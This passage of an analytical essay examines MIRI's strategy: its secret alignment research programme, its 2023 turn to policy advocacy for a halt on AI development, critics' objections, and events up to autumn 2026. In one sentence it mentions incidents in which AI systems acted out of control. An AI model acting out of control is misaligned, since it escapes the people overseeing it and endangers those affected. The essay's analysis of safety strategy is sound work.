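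MIRI had no replacement ready, so it was comparing an existing programme with whatever a search might find. The switching rule is harder to apply when nobody can estimate what the new strategy will produce. Stopping the old programme could still be right if it was nearly worthless. MIRI's possible plans included supporting several approaches at once and exploring before committing to a new one. Over the next two years it searched for a plan, discussed the problem with other groups, wrote up its views and supported its older research on a small scale.

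The failure does not show that MIRI was wrong to start the programme, because a good decision can still turn out badly. In 2017 MIRI warned donors that most of what it tried would not work. Staff later described the problem as slow progress rather than a lack of results, which is consistent with the programme having been a reasonable risk.

Yet nobody outside MIRI can tell whether the programme it announced in 2017 was a good bet. Soares wrote in 2018 that it was "very possible" the staff would clear up enough confusion in time, which could mean 10% or 60%. MIRI's announcement also didn't say what result would persuade it to stop. If MIRI had given a probability and a stopping rule, people could have judged whether it had chosen carelessly or was just unlucky.

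### What secrecy did to outside judgement

MIRI kept most of the programme private. From 2018 its researchers published a result only if someone specifically decided to release it, usually because they expected it to help safety. Soares was mainly worried that a better understanding of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI.

He compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic calculates an upper and a lower limit for each result, which makes errors easier to control but does not make computers faster. Probability theory was central to the discovery of modern machine learning. MIRI would gladly have published ideas like interval arithmetic, but its researchers could not tell in advance whether an idea would turn out to be more like probability theory.

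There were also practical reasons for the policy. Researchers said they avoided some lines of thought that might lead to something dangerous, and that they could think more freely at private retreats. They also spent less time explaining unfinished ideas to people who had little use for them. Overall, Soares expected the policy to speed up the research considerably.

He accepted that it would have substantial disadvantages. MIRI would find it harder to recruit people, would get less feedback from other scientists and would give donors less evidence to judge its work by. It planned to offset some of the recruitment problem but expected most of the other disadvantages to have their full effect.

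Donors continued to fund MIRI, which in 2020 received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, about $0.9 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from others. It spent just over $7.4 million that year, compared with about $1.9 million in 2017, although part of the increase came from moving staff during the pandemic. It still published some research but warned that this was not representative of its overall work.

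Donors depended largely on what the staff told them about the private part. Such reports are weak evidence, even from honest people. Suppose researchers report steady progress 90% of the time when a programme is on course and 70% of the time when it is failing, because they believe in the work and notice its successes first. A donor who is 50% confident that the programme is on course should become only about 56% confident after hearing a report of steady progress.

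Secrecy also made the failure less useful to others. Soares did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Another team might do well to try again if the cause was poor execution, but nobody should if the theory was flawed. MIRI's announcement contained no technical details that would help another researcher decide whether to try.

An organisation can keep its results private and still let outsiders judge them. In 2016, for example, two people working with Open Philanthropy read the paper on logical induction before MIRI made it public. MIRI could also have given a trusted outsider a list of ten milestones and published each year how many the team had reached. Donors would then have learned whether the research was on schedule without learning what it was. Neither method would have replaced ordinary scientific criticism, and both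 would have taken time from the research, but little time compared with three years of work.

### Why MIRI turned to policy in 2023

MIRI's reasons for its next change were much easier to check. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the language models behind ChatGPT, impressed some of its staff more than they had expected. The public also surprised MIRI by how seriously it took the danger. In March 2023, *TIME* published an article by Yudkowsky that called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, and it was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected researchers in the field, warned publicly about AI. The majority leader opened a US Senate forum by asking attendees how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

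Anyone could confirm these events, but their implications were much harder to judge. Attention does not necessarily lead to a treaty, and people may lose interest as quickly as they gained it. MIRI also treated the moderate success of its own communications as a reason for hope, but the public had just discovered ChatGPT. If most of the interest came from ChatGPT and from scientists like Hinton, more work by MIRI would add less than its experience in 2023 suggested.

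Although MIRI changed its strategy, its aim stayed much the same. In 2017 it hoped that a careful project would use a limited AI to end the period of danger and give humanity time to think. By 2023 it had lost confidence in this technical approach and hoped that governments would provide the time by agreeing to stop.

The change was a large reversal in other respects. Soares had written in 2018 that MIRI's strength was research and that most people concerned about AI were already doing some kind of outreach. He also thought that outreach achieves little among serious thinkers until its advocates are less confused themselves. In 2023, MIRI could say that its audience had changed and that few others were calling for a halt. But its researchers had not become good at persuading governments, so it had to hire communications staff, and its charitable status limited how much it could lobby.

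In autumn 2023 MIRI asked most of its researchers how many years away AGI was. The median answer was 9 years and the mean was 14.6. Most expected it in under ten years, but one said 52, which raised the mean. If ten people took part, for example, the other nine would have averaged about 10.4 years.

With nine years left, a new strategy has to be at least 20% more productive than the old one if the changeover takes 1.5 years, and 50% more productive if it takes three. The required gain may be higher, because governments would have to agree on a halt well before AGI arrives. MIRI was already changing its strategy by the time of the poll, so the poll cannot have caused the change.

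MIRI's leaders thought the gain was far larger than 50%, because they had so little hope left for research. If they gave policy a 0.3% chance of preventing catastrophe and research a 0.1% chance, policy would be three times as likely to succeed, and what MIRI lost by changing would hardly matter. These figures are invented. MIRI called its chances through policy "very unlikely" but gave no number. If the figures were reversed, MIRI should have stayed with research, so the decision depended on comparing two small chances that nobody knows how to measure.

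### The dissent and the critics

Lisa Thiergart, whom MIRI named in April 2024 as the manager of its research programme, was the colleague who argued in the strategy update for keeping the focus on research. She accepted that a push for regulation could help in the short term, but wanted MIRI to hire more people to do experiments. She would have directed MIRI's arguments at government science advisers, regulators and decision-makers in AI companies, and based them more on technical evidence than on philosophy.

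In her note, published in January 2024, she expected MIRI to achieve more by influencing AI companies and building a scientific consensus than by hoping for substantial regulatory success within one to three years. Neither route has clearly done better so far, since the laws in Europe and California do not stop AI development and companies have released models despite worrying test results. MIRI followed part of her advice by setting up a technical governance team, and her paper with Peter Barnett on the limits of evaluations was the kind of work she had recommended.

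Another objection, from a reader of the announcement, was that MIRI had given up on research too soon, because only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment and many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists of the late nineteenth century spent decades looking for the ether, a substance supposed to carry light. The problem might have looked hopeless to an observer in 1904, a year before Einstein showed that they did not need the ether. This is a fair objection to treating MIRI's failure as evidence about the whole field. But it does not show that a similar breakthrough is likely within nine years, since people remember the problems that Einstein solved better than those that remained unsolved.

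A long-standing critic of MIRI had thought in 2011 that it was overconfident about how quickly it could solve alignment, and he now thought it was making the same mistake in being so sure that nobody would. But he still gave a 50% chance of disaster from misaligned AI and a 50% chance of disaster even if people solved alignment, or 75% altogether, which he considered more than enough to justify a pause. He therefore agreed with much of MIRI's policy but objected to how it planned to argue for it.

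That matters because a public campaign is hard to revise. Another critic warned that if alignment research seemed to make progress over the next few years, MIRI would lose credibility and struggle to warn people about anything else. A defender of MIRI replied that it should say what it believes, and that people should trust it less if it turns out to be wrong. He added that it is much easier for policymakers to confirm that alignment is unsolved and that experts disagree about it than to confirm that solving it will take generations. A campaign based on the more modest claim would remain credible after some good news, such as the improved test results that Leike described in 2026.

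When MIRI was criticised for discouraging other researchers, one reader who had found the announcement demoralising replied that people should do what they think will work, and should not pretend to have hope to keep others trying. This is a good reason for honesty, but the discouragement is still a drawback of the strategy. If ten capable people leave alignment research because of what MIRI says, the loss could exceed the benefit of moving MIRI's whole research staff to policy.

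Soares and Yudkowsky thought that people at their present level of ability should not be trying to align superhuman AI at all. They hoped a halt would leave time to make people intelligent enough to solve the problem. Several readers asked why MIRI did not fund research on this, and others replied that it would take decades or generations. If they are right, a ten-year treaty would be too short for MIRI's plan, though it might be long enough for researchers who are more hopeful about ordinary alignment work.

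### The policy strategy up to autumn 2026

MIRI planned to hold its first formal fundraiser since 2019 at the end of 2024, but called it off because its reserves were larger than usual. It held one a year later, with a target of $6 million.

MIRI's most prominent piece of communication is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025. It argues that anyone who builds superhuman AI with present methods will cause human extinction, and calls on governments to stop its development. The book became a *New York Times* bestseller, which was good evidence that MIRI could reach a large audience, the first step of its plan. However, sales do not show how many readers changed their minds or whether any of them could influence a treaty.

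By autumn 2026 MIRI thought a worldwide conversation about AI had begun. It cited the resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, several incidents in which AI systems had acted out of control, and calls for a possible slowdown from the heads of AI companies and more than a thousand employees. It had launched a news channel, AI StopWatch, and was giving away 1,000 electronic copies of the book. Aaron Scher, writing with the support of MIRI's leaders, noted that policymakers had only recently become aware of a danger MIRI had been describing for more than two decades.

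MIRI also published a memo of statements by the Chinese government and prominent figures in China, which it believes show that China has been willing to discuss international rules for AI since at least 2017. The statements are evidence against the common objection that China would never join a treaty. But a government can express willingness without giving anything up, and agreeing to general rules is very different from agreeing to stop.

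The US government was not persuaded. In September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to pace AI development, Axios reported that President Trump rejected guardrails on the technology. The United States and China did agree that month to hold talks about AI. Talks are a necessary step towards the treaty MIRI wants, but the two governments would also hold them if they only wanted to prevent accidents while continuing to compete.

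### How much of this is due to MIRI

The calls for a slowdown fit MIRI's theory of change, but MIRI may not have caused them. They followed the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents, which gave the heads of AI companies strong reasons of their own to want a slowdown. The calls also differed from MIRI's proposal. Amodei wanted companies to coordinate the pace of development, while MIRI wants governments to halt it until people understand far more about such systems.

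If the chance of such calls was *p*₀ without MIRI's work and *p*₁ with it, the probability that they would not have happened without MIRI is, on the simplest assumptions,

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

This is about 9% with values of 60% and 66%, and 67% with values of 20% and 60%. Nobody knows the real values, and estimates will depend mainly on how much people think the incidents would have achieved alone. MIRI has argued about these dangers for longer than almost anyone, so it may have influenced people who no longer remember where they first heard the arguments. It may also have repelled some who would have listened to a more moderate group.

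Better evidence is available for some steps. A reader from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that studies public awareness of AI risk, said the group had measured how Yudkowsky's *TIME* article affected readers and found it quite effective. MIRI could commission similar tests of its book that randomly assign participants to read either a chapter or something else. It could also ask the people who called for a slowdown what had changed their minds, preferably through an interviewer who did not work for MIRI. These studies could show that a step was failing while there was still time to change it, though they would not measure the effect on extinction risk.

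MIRI has already described a goal that would suit a stopping rule, because people can check whether it has been met. MIRI said in its strategy update that if governments would not agree to a halt, it would work towards an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or stop the whole field later. For example, MIRI could choose a date by which at least one major government must have the legal authority to stop a training run and a way to check whether the company has obeyed. If no government was close to this by then, MIRI would review whether to continue the campaign, direct it at different people or return more of its staff to research.
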